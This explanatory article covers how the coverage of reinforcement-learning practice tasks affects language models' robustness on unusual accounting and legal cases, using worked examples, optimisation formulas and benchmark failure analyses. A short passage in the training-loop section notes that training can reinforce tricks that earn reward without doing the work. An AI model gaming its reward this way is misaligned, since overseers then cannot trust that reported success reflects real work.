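# How the coverage of reinforcement-learning tasks affects robustness in professional work

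## What are practice problems in reinforcement learning, and what does it mean to cover a profession?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by letting it attempt tasks, using a rule to give each attempt a numerical score, and adjusting the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it late in training. By then the model has learned to predict text from a huge collection of documents, and usually it has also gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates recorded solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model works out its own solutions.

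The early practice problems came mostly from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Developers have since moved on to office work, such as reviewing a contract or closing a month's accounts. No set of practice problems contains everything an accountant or lawyer meets in a career, and a model that has practised on the usual cases may or may not cope with the unusual ones. Robustness is how well the model performs on rare, altered or unfamiliar cases, as opposed to the average case.

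### The training loop

A task, or practice problem, is one request with its materials and its grader. An everyday example from accounting is posting a supplier invoice, which means recording in the books what the company owes, to whom and for what. The environment is the simulated setting where the model does this, including the files, accounting software and company rules. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, define an environment as the actions the model can take plus the surroundings that determine what those actions do. One of their examples is a copy of the Bloomberg terminal, a data service used by financial firms, where a task might be to find the five-year growth rates of several companies. A single copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks.

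The model opens the invoice, looks up the supplier, enters the amounts and stops. One complete attempt is called a rollout. The model chooses each word and action partly by chance, so a second rollout on the same invoice will go somewhat differently. The grader turns each rollout into a reward, often a number between 0 and 1. For an invoice, the grader can be a simple program that compares the entry with the correct one. Much professional work has no single correct answer. In those cases the grader is often a second language model that marks the result against a rubric, a list of criteria that usually comes from an expert. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives the example of a vendor that sells a copy of PowerPoint together with a rubric for slide presentations, and may hire management consultants or designers to write the rubric.

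The last step is the update, in which a training algorithm changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the actions in the better rollouts become more probable. Then the loop starts again with another task. Because the algorithm has access only to the reward, and not to what the task's designer intended, tricks that earn reward without doing the work also become more probable.

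A raw reward is hard to interpret because a score of 0.6 may be poor on an easy invoice and excellent on a difficult one. Some older methods train a second model to predict the expected score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, instead has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the group's average as the expected score. Suppose an invoice in a foreign currency has a rubric with five equally weighted criteria (supplier account, accounting period, exchange rate, tax code, supporting document attached), and four rollouts turn out as follows.

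| Rollout | Criteria met | Reward | Reward minus group average (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all five | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| B | all except the tax code | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| C | supplier account and document | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| D | supplier account only | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The original version of GRPO also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here about 0.32, which puts easy and hard tasks on a similar scale. The update then makes what the model did in A and B more probable and what it did in C and D less probable. In the basic form of the method, every step of a rollout gets the same number, so B raises the probability of its wrong tax code along with that of its four correct decisions. If C and D chose the same wrong code, they outweigh B's effect, because the differences for that code, before division, add up to 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.4, compared with +0.4 for the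 right code in A. Groups are larger in practice (people whom Barber and Denain interviewed mentioned 64 or 128 rollouts per task), and a group in which every attempt earns the same reward gives no signal.

GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so a model can learn from it that one way of handling a particular invoice is better than another. It provides no direct information about a kind of invoice that no task contains. How the model handles such an invoice carries over from other practice or from earlier stages of training.

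### One job in 1,024 variants

Dividing up the job makes it easier to see what a set of tasks might leave out. The worked example below describes a supplier invoice by five attributes, each with four possible values.

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| State of the document | complete; order number missing; partly illegible; duplicate of an earlier invoice |
| Accounting period | current month; next month; last month, books still open; last month, books closed |
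| Currency | the company's own; foreign, rate on file; foreign, no rate on file; two currencies on one invoice |
| Tax treatment | standard rate; reduced rate; exempt; reverse charge (the buyer, not the supplier, accounts for the tax) |
| Type of supplier | domestic company; foreign company; company in the same group; self-employed person |

Five attributes with four values each give 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 combinations. Some hardly ever occur and tax law may rule out a few, but this is one of the simplest jobs in an accounts department.

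Posting the invoice can also be divided into steps. Someone has to read the document, match it to an order, choose the accounting period, convert the currency, pick the tax code and make the entry. Each step is a subtask, which a model can practise and a grader can mark separately.

An edge case is a rare situation in which the usual procedure gives the wrong result. For example, a clerk usually books an invoice in the month it belongs to, but if the books for that month have closed, the entry has to go into an open month or to someone with the authority to reopen the old one. A rare invoice that the usual steps handle correctly, such as one from a supplier with a very odd name, is not an edge case. Some edge cases arise only when two conditions occur together. Many corporate groups fix an internal exchange rate for bills between their own companies, so in these groups the market rate is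 right for other foreign invoices but wrong for those from a sister company.

A slice is a subset of cases that share a feature, such as all invoices in a foreign currency. That slice makes up 768 of the 1,024 combinations in the table, because three of the four currency values involve foreign money. In a firm that buys mostly from domestic suppliers, though, it might be one invoice in fifty. Slices can overlap, so the sister company's euro invoice belongs to both the foreign-currency slice and the same-group slice.

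Coverage is the share of a field's situations and steps that a task set contains, under a stated way of dividing the field. The result depends heavily on how the field is divided. Four well-chosen invoices can include each of the 20 values in the table once, which covers 100% of the values but only 4 of the 1,024 combinations, or 0.4%. Both figures are correct, and a vendor could quote either. There are also formulas for levels of coverage between these two. Even full coverage of the table is not full coverage of the job. The table has no attribute for a supplier whose bank details have suddenly changed, a common sign of fraud, so a task set with all 1,024 combinations could omit that situation.

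### Degrees of unfamiliarity

Researchers test what a model has learned by giving it held-out tasks, which they keep out of training. How much the test shows depends on how much these tasks differ from the training tasks, and there are roughly four degrees of difference.

The case closest to the training set is a new instance of a familiar type. A model that has practised on complete domestic invoices at the standard tax rate gets another one, with a different supplier and different amounts. The next closest is a new combination of known features. For example, the training set included foreign invoices and invoices from sister companies, but no foreign invoices from sister companies. A model that treats the features as independent will do well on many such combinations and badly on those where the features interact, as with the internal exchange rate.

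A new kind of task is further from the practice problems. For example, a model that has only posted invoices might be asked to reconcile a bank account or estimate the month's unbilled costs. It can reuse some subtasks, such as converting a currency, but has to work out the order of the steps. A new profession or a new harness is furthest away. The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its context, which is the text the model can see at each step. Moving from accounting to contract review changes the content of the work, while changing the harness can leave the invoice the same but change how the model works on it, including the names of the tools and how much of its earlier steps it can still see.

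The boundaries depend on how finely we divide the field. An invoice payable in a cryptocurrency has a value that isn't in the table, so it falls between a new combination and a new kind of task. The scale still helps us interpret claims. If a company trains a model on 90% of the tasks from one simulated firm and tests it on the other 10%, a good score shows that the model can handle new instances and perhaps new combinations. It gives little reason to expect that the model will do well with another firm's software.

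Transfer is improvement on kinds of tasks that were absent from training. Industry opinions about what produces it are fairly impressionistic. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but do not transfer as well to other abilities. A researcher in the same interviews wanted tasks to resemble one another and draw on common skills, which is in tension with the idea that more variety is always better.

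### What an average hides

Suppose that 95% of a company's invoices are routine and 5% are exceptional, and that a model posts 96% of the routine ones correctly and 20% of the exceptional ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 92.2%. Despite this high overall accuracy, the model gets four out of five exceptional invoices wrong, and these mistakes make up slightly more than half of all its errors (4.0 of the 7.8 percentage points).

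The average is also a poor guide to what to fix. Raising routine accuracy from 96% to 98% adds 1.9 percentage points to the average. Accuracy on exceptional cases would have to rise from 20% to 58% to add as much, so a developer who watches only the average has good reason to work on routine cases. Ordinary tests may not reveal the problem either. A random sample of 100 invoices contains about five exceptional ones. A model whose true accuracy on exceptional invoices is 20% would get none of the five right about a third of the time, and two or more right about a quarter of the time.

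A direct remedy is to report worst-slice accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any single slice, which is 20% in the example. Like coverage, this measure depends on how the cases are divided, since splitting a slice into smaller ones can lower the minimum but never raise it. It is also sensitive to noise. Among many small slices, one will score badly by chance, so the measure is informative only if every slice contains a reasonable number of cases.

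Averages can also hide inconsistency. A measure often written pass^k gives the chance that a model gets the same task right k times in a row. Two models can both average 90% over a set of tasks even if one always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth, while the other has a 90% chance on every task. With k = 8, the first still scores 90%, but the second scores 0.9^8, or about 43%. An employer can work around the first model's failures by giving the tenth task to a person, but can't tell in advance which of the second model's invoices will need checking. It is still necessary to look at slices of the tasks separately, because a model that consistently fails every invoice for a closed month loses very little on pass^k if such invoices are rare.

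### Who builds the tasks, and what they cost

Barber and Denain found that several kinds of groups build environments: startups that make nothing else, older data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, the AI developers' own teams, and software companies that work with a developer on environments for their own product. Plato, a San Francisco startup, pays professionals in finance, accounting and other fields to rebuild their jobs as simulations, according to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company says it grades both the result and how the model reached it, including whether the model followed the rules.

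Some of the settings are elaborate. Turing has invented a pillow manufacturer named Cirrus Sleep, whose staff have salaries and personal lives. Such workplaces contain financial records, performance reviews, internal emails, disputes and even office gossip, according to WOWO, an Indiana radio station that summarised an article in The Atlantic in late 2026. A simulated wrongful-death suit against an assisted-living facility comes with more than 100 fictional documents, including Medicaid records and a death certificate. When many tasks share one simulated company, practitioners call that company a "world". The extra material is presumably there because, in a real office, the fact that changes the answer is often in somebody's email rather than on the invoice.

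Other vendors start from real records. The Paris company OOAK licenses emails, chats and project files from businesses with 50 to 500 employees, Shao reported in December (*Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*, 2026). It pays $50,000 to $1 million per deal, and about 70 organisations have signed, including law and finance firms. Its software gives each person the same substitute name in every file, so a decision can still be traced from an email to a project ticket. All these figures come from the company, and the revenue in the headline is extrapolated from two months. A competitor, Micro1, plans to spend $1 billion on company data within a year. One of its products is a company's records frozen at a certain date, from which the model has to continue the work, according to Inc. Russia, citing Business Insider. Real records include odd cases that nobody has to imagine, but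 only as often as they happened, so many edge cases will appear once or not at all.

Experts' pay varies widely. PYMNTS, a financial news site, cites a Bloomberg report of advertisements offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour. Mercor advertises $60 to $150 an hour for lawyers and $60 to $180 for finance experts, with an average of $111 across the platform, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. The work is mostly part-time. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) puts Mercor's payments to its 30,000 contractors at more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each a day, which is little more than an hour's pay at the average rate. Báo Mới's *Doanh nghiệp AI chi tiền mua chất xám của bác sĩ* reports the view of Antonio Casilli, a professor at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, that well-paid experts take part in a small share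 of projects and ordinary workers in precarious conditions do the rest.

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted prices of $200 to $2,000 for a finished task. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. At the ordinary price, one task for each of the 1,024 invoices in the table would cost between about $200,000 and $2 million. Mechanize, which sells environments, estimates that computing for the training runs adds about $2,400 per task. Nobody is likely to spend that much on invoice posting, so every builder has to choose which situations to include.

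Outsiders see little of how developers choose tasks. OOAK's chief executive told Shao that developers compete with one another and tell even their suppliers only what the suppliers need to know. The suppliers have a financial interest in how far training transfers. Shao points out that if a model can apply what it learns on one task to related work, a developer may need to buy fewer examples. A vendor therefore profits from evidence that its own tasks transfer widely, and just as much from evidence that models fail in areas where a developer has not yet bought tasks.

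## Why would a model fail on cases its training left out?

Some reasons to expect failure follow from probability and from the formula that training maximises, so readers can assess them without trusting a vendor's results. The simplest is that a random selection of tasks will miss some cases.

### Situations that never come up

Suppose one kind of case makes up a share p of an office's files, and a builder turns n randomly chosen files into tasks. Each chosen file has probability 1 − p of being some other kind, so the probability that none of the n tasks covers that kind is (1 − p)^n.

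An office's files might be 80% routine, with the other 20% split evenly among 100 unusual kinds, so that each kind makes up 1 file in 500. If a model trains on 1,000 tasks drawn at random from these files, each unusual kind has a 0.998^1,000, or about 13.5%, chance of being absent, so on average about 13.5 of the 100 kinds never appear. Each absent kind makes up 0.2% of later files, so together they account for about 2.7%, or 270 files in every 10,000. About 27 more kinds appear exactly once, so the model has only one file from which to learn each of those exceptions.

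Doubling the set to 2,000 tasks cuts the number of missing kinds to about two, and the share of files belonging to them to about 36 in 10,000. But these figures depend on how many kinds the unusual files divide into. If the same 20% of files consisted of 1,000 kinds, each making up 1 in 5,000 files, 1,000 tasks would miss about 819 of them, and more than 16% of later files would be of a kind the model had never practised. The number of tasks isn't enough to determine this unseen share, but statistical methods can estimate it from the tasks already collected.

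Few builders draw tasks purely at random. An experienced accountant can deliberately write tasks about closed months, and this oversampling gets many more known exceptions into the task set than the formula suggests. The formula fits best when a vendor turns a company's real records into tasks, but it still applies to situations nobody thought to add.

### Procedures that earn the same reward

A model could post an invoice in two ways. Under procedure A, it reads the date and enters the invoice in that month. Under procedure B, it does the same but first checks whether the month is still open. If the month is closed, it passes the invoice to the controller, the person in charge of the books, instead of entering it.

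| Invoice | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| Month still open | 1 | 1 |
| Month closed | 0 | 1 |

If q is the share of training tasks with a closed month, B's average reward exceeds A's by q. When q is zero, the two procedures get the same reward, and neither more invoices for open months nor held-out tasks from the same source would distinguish them. Many training setups also subtract a small penalty for extra steps. With a penalty k for the lookup, B's advantage becomes q − k, so at k = 0.01 training favours A, the worse procedure, when fewer than 1% of the tasks involve a closed month.

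D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They trained image, language and medical-record models repeatedly, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The copies performed alike on ordinary test data but differently on stress tests, which are sets of cases designed to probe a particular behaviour. This disagreement suggests that the training data didn't settle how to handle those cases, because data that taught a wrong rule should have led every copy to make the same mistake. The experiments used models that learned from labelled examples, so they don't show how large the effect is for reinforcement learning on invoices.

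Reinforcement learning adds a complication because the model acts several times in a row and can gather information as it goes. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh et al., 2021) illustrates this with a guessing game. A program has to name what a picture shows. After each wrong guess, it loses a point and tries the same picture again. It learns to name the training pictures correctly on the first guess, so its training score doesn't depend on what it would do after a wrong one. Two programs with perfect training scores can therefore perform very differently on a new picture. If the new picture has a 50% chance of being a shirt, 30% a coat and 20% a dress, a program that always repeats its best guess has a 50% chance of answering "shirt" every time and never being right. A program that tries the most likely remaining answer after each wrong guess needs 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3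 = 1.7 guesses on average.

Their name for this predicament is an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see everything that matters. In the epistemic version, what the agent cannot see is which environment it is in, because its limited training is compatible with several. The best policy π then maximises the average over the possibilities,

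J(π) = E[J_M(π)], with M drawn from P(M | D),

where M is a possible environment, J_M(π) is the expected reward in it, and P(M | D) is how probable M is given the training experience D. Ordinary training maximises reward in the training environments alone, which can discourage useful caution. For a robot zookeeper in an unfamiliar zoo, it pays to peek and see which animals are where, but in zoos it already knows, peeking only wastes time. On Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, an algorithm that Ghosh and colleagues derived from this idea coped better with unseen levels than existing methods did.

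Looking up the month in procedure B corresponds to peeking. The comparison fits quite well because a company has one policy on closed months, and the model can find out what it is. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), which builds on the epistemic POMDP, likewise describes a single real environment, where the uncertainty is only a lack of knowledge about it.

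Adding tasks helps if the new tasks separate the procedures. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) distinguish between adding tasks under fixed rules and adding environments with different rules. They count two environments as different only if some way of acting would produce different responses in each. By that test, a second simulated company with a new name but identical software and closing rules does not count as a new environment. A builder can add a task with a closed month to an existing company, but a model that has to work for many companies also needs training in some that treat closed months differently. This is a position paper and relies on argument. Zhang and colleagues largely accept that if an agent will always work under the same rules, more varied tasks within one environment may bring most of the practical benefit.

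### How little a rare case weighs

Even when a rare case is in the task set, it may have little influence. Standard training maximises the average reward,

J_avg(θ) = Σ p_c J_c(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, p_c for the share of tasks of kind c, and J_c(θ) for the expected reward on that kind. A kind that makes up 1 task in 500 enters the sum with a weight of 0.002. If each update uses 100 randomly chosen tasks, 82% of the updates contain no example of it, and in the meantime ordinary invoices keep reinforcing the usual procedure.

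GRPO changes these proportions, because a task drops out of the update when all its rollouts earn the same reward. If a model has mastered routine work and 95% of the other tasks drop out, a rare kind of task with mixed results rises from 0.2% of all tasks to about 4% of those left in the update. But if the model fails the rare kind in every rollout, that kind drops out too. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Task GRPO* that some kinds of puzzle drop out much more often than others, so a kind can make up a much smaller share of the update than of the tasks. *Chem-R* (2025), a paper on a chemistry model, likewise describes plain training on a mixture as favouring kinds of task that are easy or have plenty of data.

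The alternative is to maximise the reward on the worst slice,

max over θ of min over c of J_c(θ).

Under this objective a gain on the weakest slice counts in full, however rare the slice is, and a gain anywhere else counts for nothing until another slice becomes the weakest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, compared the two objectives on three classification problems where a shortcut works for most examples. In a set of 4,795 bird photographs called Waterbirds, for instance, most waterbirds have water behind them, and only 56 photographs show a waterbird on land. A model can do well by looking at the background. CelebA pairs hair colour with gender in photographs of celebrities, and MultiNLI asks whether one sentence contradicts another, with words like "never" as the misleading clue. These are the test accuracies when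 Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early:

| Data set | Average, ordinary training | Average, worst-group training | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy falls by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points, while worst-group accuracy rises by 12 to 79. The Waterbirds comparison somewhat overstates the gain, since ordinary training reached 60.0% on the worst group when it ran to the end. On CelebA and MultiNLI, the worst-group objective made almost no difference when training ran to the end, because the models already got nearly every training example right, including the rare ones, leaving hardly any errors to reweight. They had in effect memorised the rare examples without learning what those examples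 had in common. If a builder has only one closed-month invoice, giving it a hundred times the weight may likewise teach the model only that invoice.

Worst-group training sometimes makes a model less accurate on ordinary cases. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that, on one artificial data set, this training raised accuracy on the minority from almost zero to about half but lowered accuracy on the majority. On another version of the same data, the model stayed accurate on the majority.

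Ramesh and colleagues tried the idea on language models. When they maximised only the worst result, nearly all the weight went to whichever kind of puzzle was weakest at the time, and training almost ignored an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown for long stretches. Their remedy also considers how fast each kind is improving, and has a setting for how much the weakest counts. With nine kinds of puzzle, a high setting raised accuracy on the weakest by 16 percentage points over GRPO and by 6 over a stronger method, but average accuracy fell as the setting was raised. With three kinds, both the weakest and the average accuracy improved. Improving the weakest kind therefore often lowers the average, but not always, at least on puzzles with checkable answers.

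Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose worst-slice training lowered the model's accuracy in posting routine invoices from 96% to 90% and raised it from 20% to 80% on exceptional ones. A company where 5% of invoices are exceptional would then see 57 more routine errors and 30 fewer exceptional ones per 1,000 invoices. It would gain only if an exceptional error cost more than 57/30 = 1.9 times as much as a routine one. That seems plausible when the exceptional error is an entry in a closed year and a typical routine error is a wrong cost code, but it isn't certain.

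Someone also has to define the slices. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, avoid this by grouping mathematics problems according to how often the model currently solves them. Giving more weight to the hard groups raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by about 10% in relative terms. But hard cases aren't necessarily rare, and a group of difficult invoices may consist mostly of common ones with poor scans. No weighting scheme can help with a kind of case that is absent from the tasks.

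### Rules with exceptions to their exceptions

Law and accounting are especially exposed to this problem because so much of their content is general rules with exceptions. One example is British value-added tax, which an accounts department has to get right on ordinary invoices. Under Schedule 8 of the Value Added Tax Act 1994, most food is taxed at 0%, but confectionery is taxed at the standard rate of 20%. Cakes and biscuits are excepted from the confectionery rule and taxed at 0%, unless they are biscuits covered with chocolate, which are taxed at 20%.

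| Product from a grocery wholesaler | Rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | 0% | food |
| Boiled sweets | 20% | confectionery |
| Plain biscuits | 0% | biscuits escape the confectionery rule |
| Chocolate-covered biscuits | 20% | but not with a chocolate covering |
| Chocolate-covered cake | 0% | the chocolate rule is only about biscuits |

A model could learn that food has a rate of 0% unless it is a sweet or has chocolate on it. This rule is right for the first four products and wrong for the cake. If no practice invoice includes a chocolate cake, the model earns the same reward for following this shortcut as for following the Act. Nested exceptions also quickly become rare. If each layer of exceptions applied to a tenth of the cases in the layer above, an exception three layers down would occur once in 1,000 cases, and a set of 1,000 random tasks would have a 37% chance of not including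 it.

In 1991 a tribunal had to decide whether Jaffa Cakes, small sponge discs with orange jelly and a chocolate top, were cakes or chocolate-covered biscuits. It found features of both and decided that they were cakes. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gives a general explanation for such disputes in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*. He argues that law has to refer to classes of people, acts, things and circumstances, so it depends on people's ability to recognise particular things as members of a class. He calls the uncertainty that remains at the edges of these classes "open texture".

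Hart's best-known illustration is an imaginary rule banning vehicles from a park. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts how he used it in a 1958 debate with Lon Fuller to argue that rules have a core of clear applications and a penumbra of doubtful ones. A car is clearly a vehicle, while roller skates are debatable. Fuller replied with the example of a military truck that some citizens want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is as much a vehicle as any car, but it's doubtful that the rule was meant for it. Cases like Fuller's are probably harder for a model than Jaffa Cakes, because nothing in the wording of the rule signals a problem.

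Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, thinks Hart was mainly arguing for a policy, that judges should apply rules in a way that leaves them room for discretion, and not that language itself makes some questions unanswerable. If so, the text doesn't settle a disputed case, and someone with authority has to choose the answer. A model that confidently gives a tax code for a new snack is then making a mistake, even if a tribunal later agrees with the code. It would do better to flag the doubt, but training on undisputed products doesn't reward flagging.

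### What the model may already know

The explanation so far leaves out what a model learns before it starts the practice tasks. A large language model's earlier training text very probably included the VAT Act, the tax authority's guidance on biscuits, several accounts of the Jaffa Cake case and many accounting textbooks. The model can therefore have learned about an exception that is missing from all 1,000 tasks. Reinforcement learning is often designed to preserve this earlier learning. For example, the objective that Ramesh and colleagues use subtracts a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from.

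Let h be the share of unpractised exceptions that the model handles correctly anyway. In the office with 100 unusual kinds, the kinds missing from training cause errors in 2.7% × (1 − h) of the files. If h is 80%, that is 54 errors in 10,000 files, compared with 270 if h were 0. A model that gets 4% of the routine files wrong would make 320 errors on them, so the missing kinds would be a fairly minor problem.

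Habits could generalise even more widely than facts. A model that looks up the governing rule before it enters anything, and passes real conflicts to a person, can handle a closed month or an internal exchange rate without having practised either. Accounting suits this approach because most of its rules are written down. A general habit is also more likely to outweigh the step penalty. A lookup that helps only with closed months, which make up 0.2% of the tasks, isn't worth a penalty of 1%. A single check of the company's manual that helps with all 100 unusual kinds of task is useful in 20% of the tasks, so training would favour it strongly. On this view, a task set needs enough exceptions to make checking worthwhile, but it can leave out most of the individual kinds.

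A model may know about an exception and still fail to notice when it applies. For example, it may explain closed accounting periods perfectly when asked, yet post an invoice to a closed month because nothing on the invoice shows that the month is closed. Company-specific rules are absent from public text, so for these the model depends entirely on its habit of checking for them. That habit depends on training that rewards it, and a task set made up of routine cases discourages it.

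A stricter form of the usual transfer experiment could decide between the two views. Researchers would train copies of one model on three task sets of equal size: a routine set, a mixed set with many kinds of exception but no closed months, and a full set that also includes closed months. Before training, they would question the model to record its existing knowledge of closed months. After training, they would test every copy on matched pairs of invoices that differ only in whether the month is open, a design D'Amour and colleagues call a contrastive evaluation.

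If earlier knowledge is enough, copies trained on the routine set should do about as well on closed months as copies trained on the full set. If habits carry over, copies trained on the mixed set should match the full-set copies and beat the routine-set ones, and the rollout records should show the model looking up the month. If only practice on the case itself helps, the full-set copies should do much better than both of the others. Training several copies per set with different random seeds would show whether the routine set leaves the choice of procedure to chance. The researchers could then repeat the test with an invented rule that appears only in the simulated company's manual, so that the model could succeed only by looking it up. With 100 closed-month invoices, they could measure each copy's accuracy to within about ten percentage points, enough to detect differences as large as those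 in the bird photographs.

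## Where do models fail in law and accounting today?

Published tests of professional work are much less controlled than that experiment would be. Most mix routine and exceptional cases. Leading models' scores in late 2026 ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the test. To interpret a score, we need to know how the test's makers chose the tasks and what they counted as success. Several makers sell training data and so have an interest in the results.

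### Simplified tasks and full ones

The best models now do better than junior accountants on short, clearly specified accounting tasks. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), a study for the data supplier Mercor, compared 12 accountants with models on simplified versions of four month-end tasks. The accountants averaged about 37%, and the best reached about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and took less than ten minutes for each. Asianet Newsable's *AI vs Accountants* reports that the accountants were all licensed and averaged 5.5 years' experience. The tasks involved finding details in documents, choosing the right numbers, calculating and filling in a table, but not asking clients questions.

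The full tasks come from *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), which Mercor built with Ramp, a finance software company. It has 160 tasks in ten worlds, each a fictional company at the end of a month. The model gets a short request without a list of files, and has to find the seven or eight it needs. Experts wrote a rubric for each task, with 13.7 criteria on average, and a language model marks the work against it. In a trial, the marking model agreed with human experts on 97% of the criteria.

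| Task type | What the model has to do | Tasks | Best score in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | compare two sets of records and explain the differences | 61 | 59.4% |
| Data entry | post invoices, bills and other transactions | 26 | 58.6% |
| Variance analysis | explain why results differ from the budget or an earlier period | 28 | 57.2% |
| Schedules and accruals | work out which costs and income belong to the month, whatever the payment date | 45 | 51.0% |

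Claude Fable 5 had the best overall score, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. It got everything right in only 9.5% of its attempts, and no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks right in all eight attempts. In 58% of the tasks, none of the nine models produced a fully correct answer, although Mercor (2026) reported that at least one model earned some credit on more than 95% of them.

By November 2026, the highest score on Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* was 71.5%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the leader, but two other models were within about one percentage point of it, and the margins of error are almost five points. The test had also shrunk to 100 tasks, with scores averaged over four attempts instead of three, so the 15-point rise isn't a like-for-like measure of progress.

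Scores fell from 100% on the simplified tasks to 56% or 71% on the full ones. The exceptional work in the full tasks could explain this gap, but the full tasks are also longer, involve more files and leave the method to the model, and any of these differences could account for it. Benchek and colleagues also started with 599 candidate tasks, on which leading models mostly scored well, and kept the worlds where three of those models did worst, so models would presumably do better on a typical month's work.

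The test omits some important exceptions. Benchek and colleagues left out tax, foreign currencies and groups of companies, so a euro invoice from a sister company couldn't appear. They also removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or to ask for more information. The test therefore doesn't penalize a model for posting a doubtful entry that it should have passed to the controller.

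### Four reasons for a wrong answer

A model can get an unusual invoice wrong because it hasn't learned the rule, or because it has learned the rule but skips the check that would show it applies. It can also misread a document, for example by taking a figure from the wrong column, or make a slip in a long chain of steps. The first two errors may point to missing training cases, since practice on those cases could have taught the rule or rewarded the check. Misreadings and slips also happen on routine invoices, so they are weaker evidence of a gap in coverage.

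Benchek and colleagues took 74 low-scoring rollouts from the three best models and had a language model label the failure in each. Their labels correspond only roughly to these four causes.

| Label | Failures | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty non-numeric reasoning | 22 | unknown rule or skipped check |
| Wrong way of filtering, joining or adding up data | 16 | misreading |
| Ignoring the request or misunderstanding it | 8 | misreading |
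| Dropping a correct earlier result | 7 | long chain |
| Incomplete search for files | 6 | skipped check |
| Misapplying an if-then rule | 5 | unknown rule or skipped check |
| Missing key information in an open file | 4 | misreading |
| Failing to combine sources | 3 | misreading |
| Poor planning or self-correction | 3 | long chain |

On this reading, 33 of the 74 failures could come from missing training cases, and the other 41 probably have different causes. The 33 are an upper limit, because many may be ordinary mistakes of judgement. In one, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 that a donor had restricted to a particular use. The release required the donor's written authorisation, but the model accepted a programme director's report instead. This looks like a skipped check, but the model may not have known what counts as authorisation.

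Benchek and colleagues gave none of the 74 failures the label "exception blindness", which means applying a general rule without looking for a documented exception. Exceptions may still have caused some of the failures, since a missed exception can easily end up under another label. For example, in a case they describe from a simulated law firm, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had to check whether the firm had correctly recorded costs that it had advanced for clients. The two records it compared both showed a balance of zero, and it concluded that the accounts needed no correction. But the firm had booked $23,500 in fees for outside lawyers as its own expense when it should have recorded them as an advance. The authorisation was in an addendum that the model never opened. Benchek and colleagues classify this as incomplete information gathering, but it's also an edge case, because agreement between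 two records normally means that nothing is wrong.

No label covers not knowing an accounting rule. Their definition of a reasoning failure requires that the model have the right information available, so the 22 cases of faulty non-numeric reasoning may include some where the model had the information in its files but didn't know the accounting principle needed to use it. Missing knowledge was common in older models. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Accounting Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 and the Chinese GLM models and attributed more than half of the errors to misunderstood principles or gaps in knowledge. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

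The software around the model, or harness, seems to explain few of the failures. None of the 74 involved tool use, and replacing the standard harness with one modelled on Ramp's raised scores by an average of only 1.2 percentage points. Of the eight models tested with both harnesses, only Grok 4.5 improved by more than chance could easily explain.

A shortage of computing isn't a good general explanation either. Benchek and colleagues gave five models budgets of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 11.8% at $1 to 55.2% at $50, mainly because a dollar buys only about 71,000 of its tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. With the $1 budget, it scored zero on 39% of the tasks. Muse Spark 1.1 gets about 645,000 tokens for a dollar, and its score rose only 4.7 points over the same range.

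A larger budget therefore helps, at least up to a point. Yet within a given budget, models often scored lower on the tasks where they spent more, probably because hard tasks use more tokens and still go badly. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within groups reverses across them. Unusually heavy spending on a reconciliation therefore suggests that the task is difficult rather than that the model is being thorough. The $50 limit constrained at most 17% of any model's attempts, so most of the remaining failures had some other cause.

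### Errors that build up over the months

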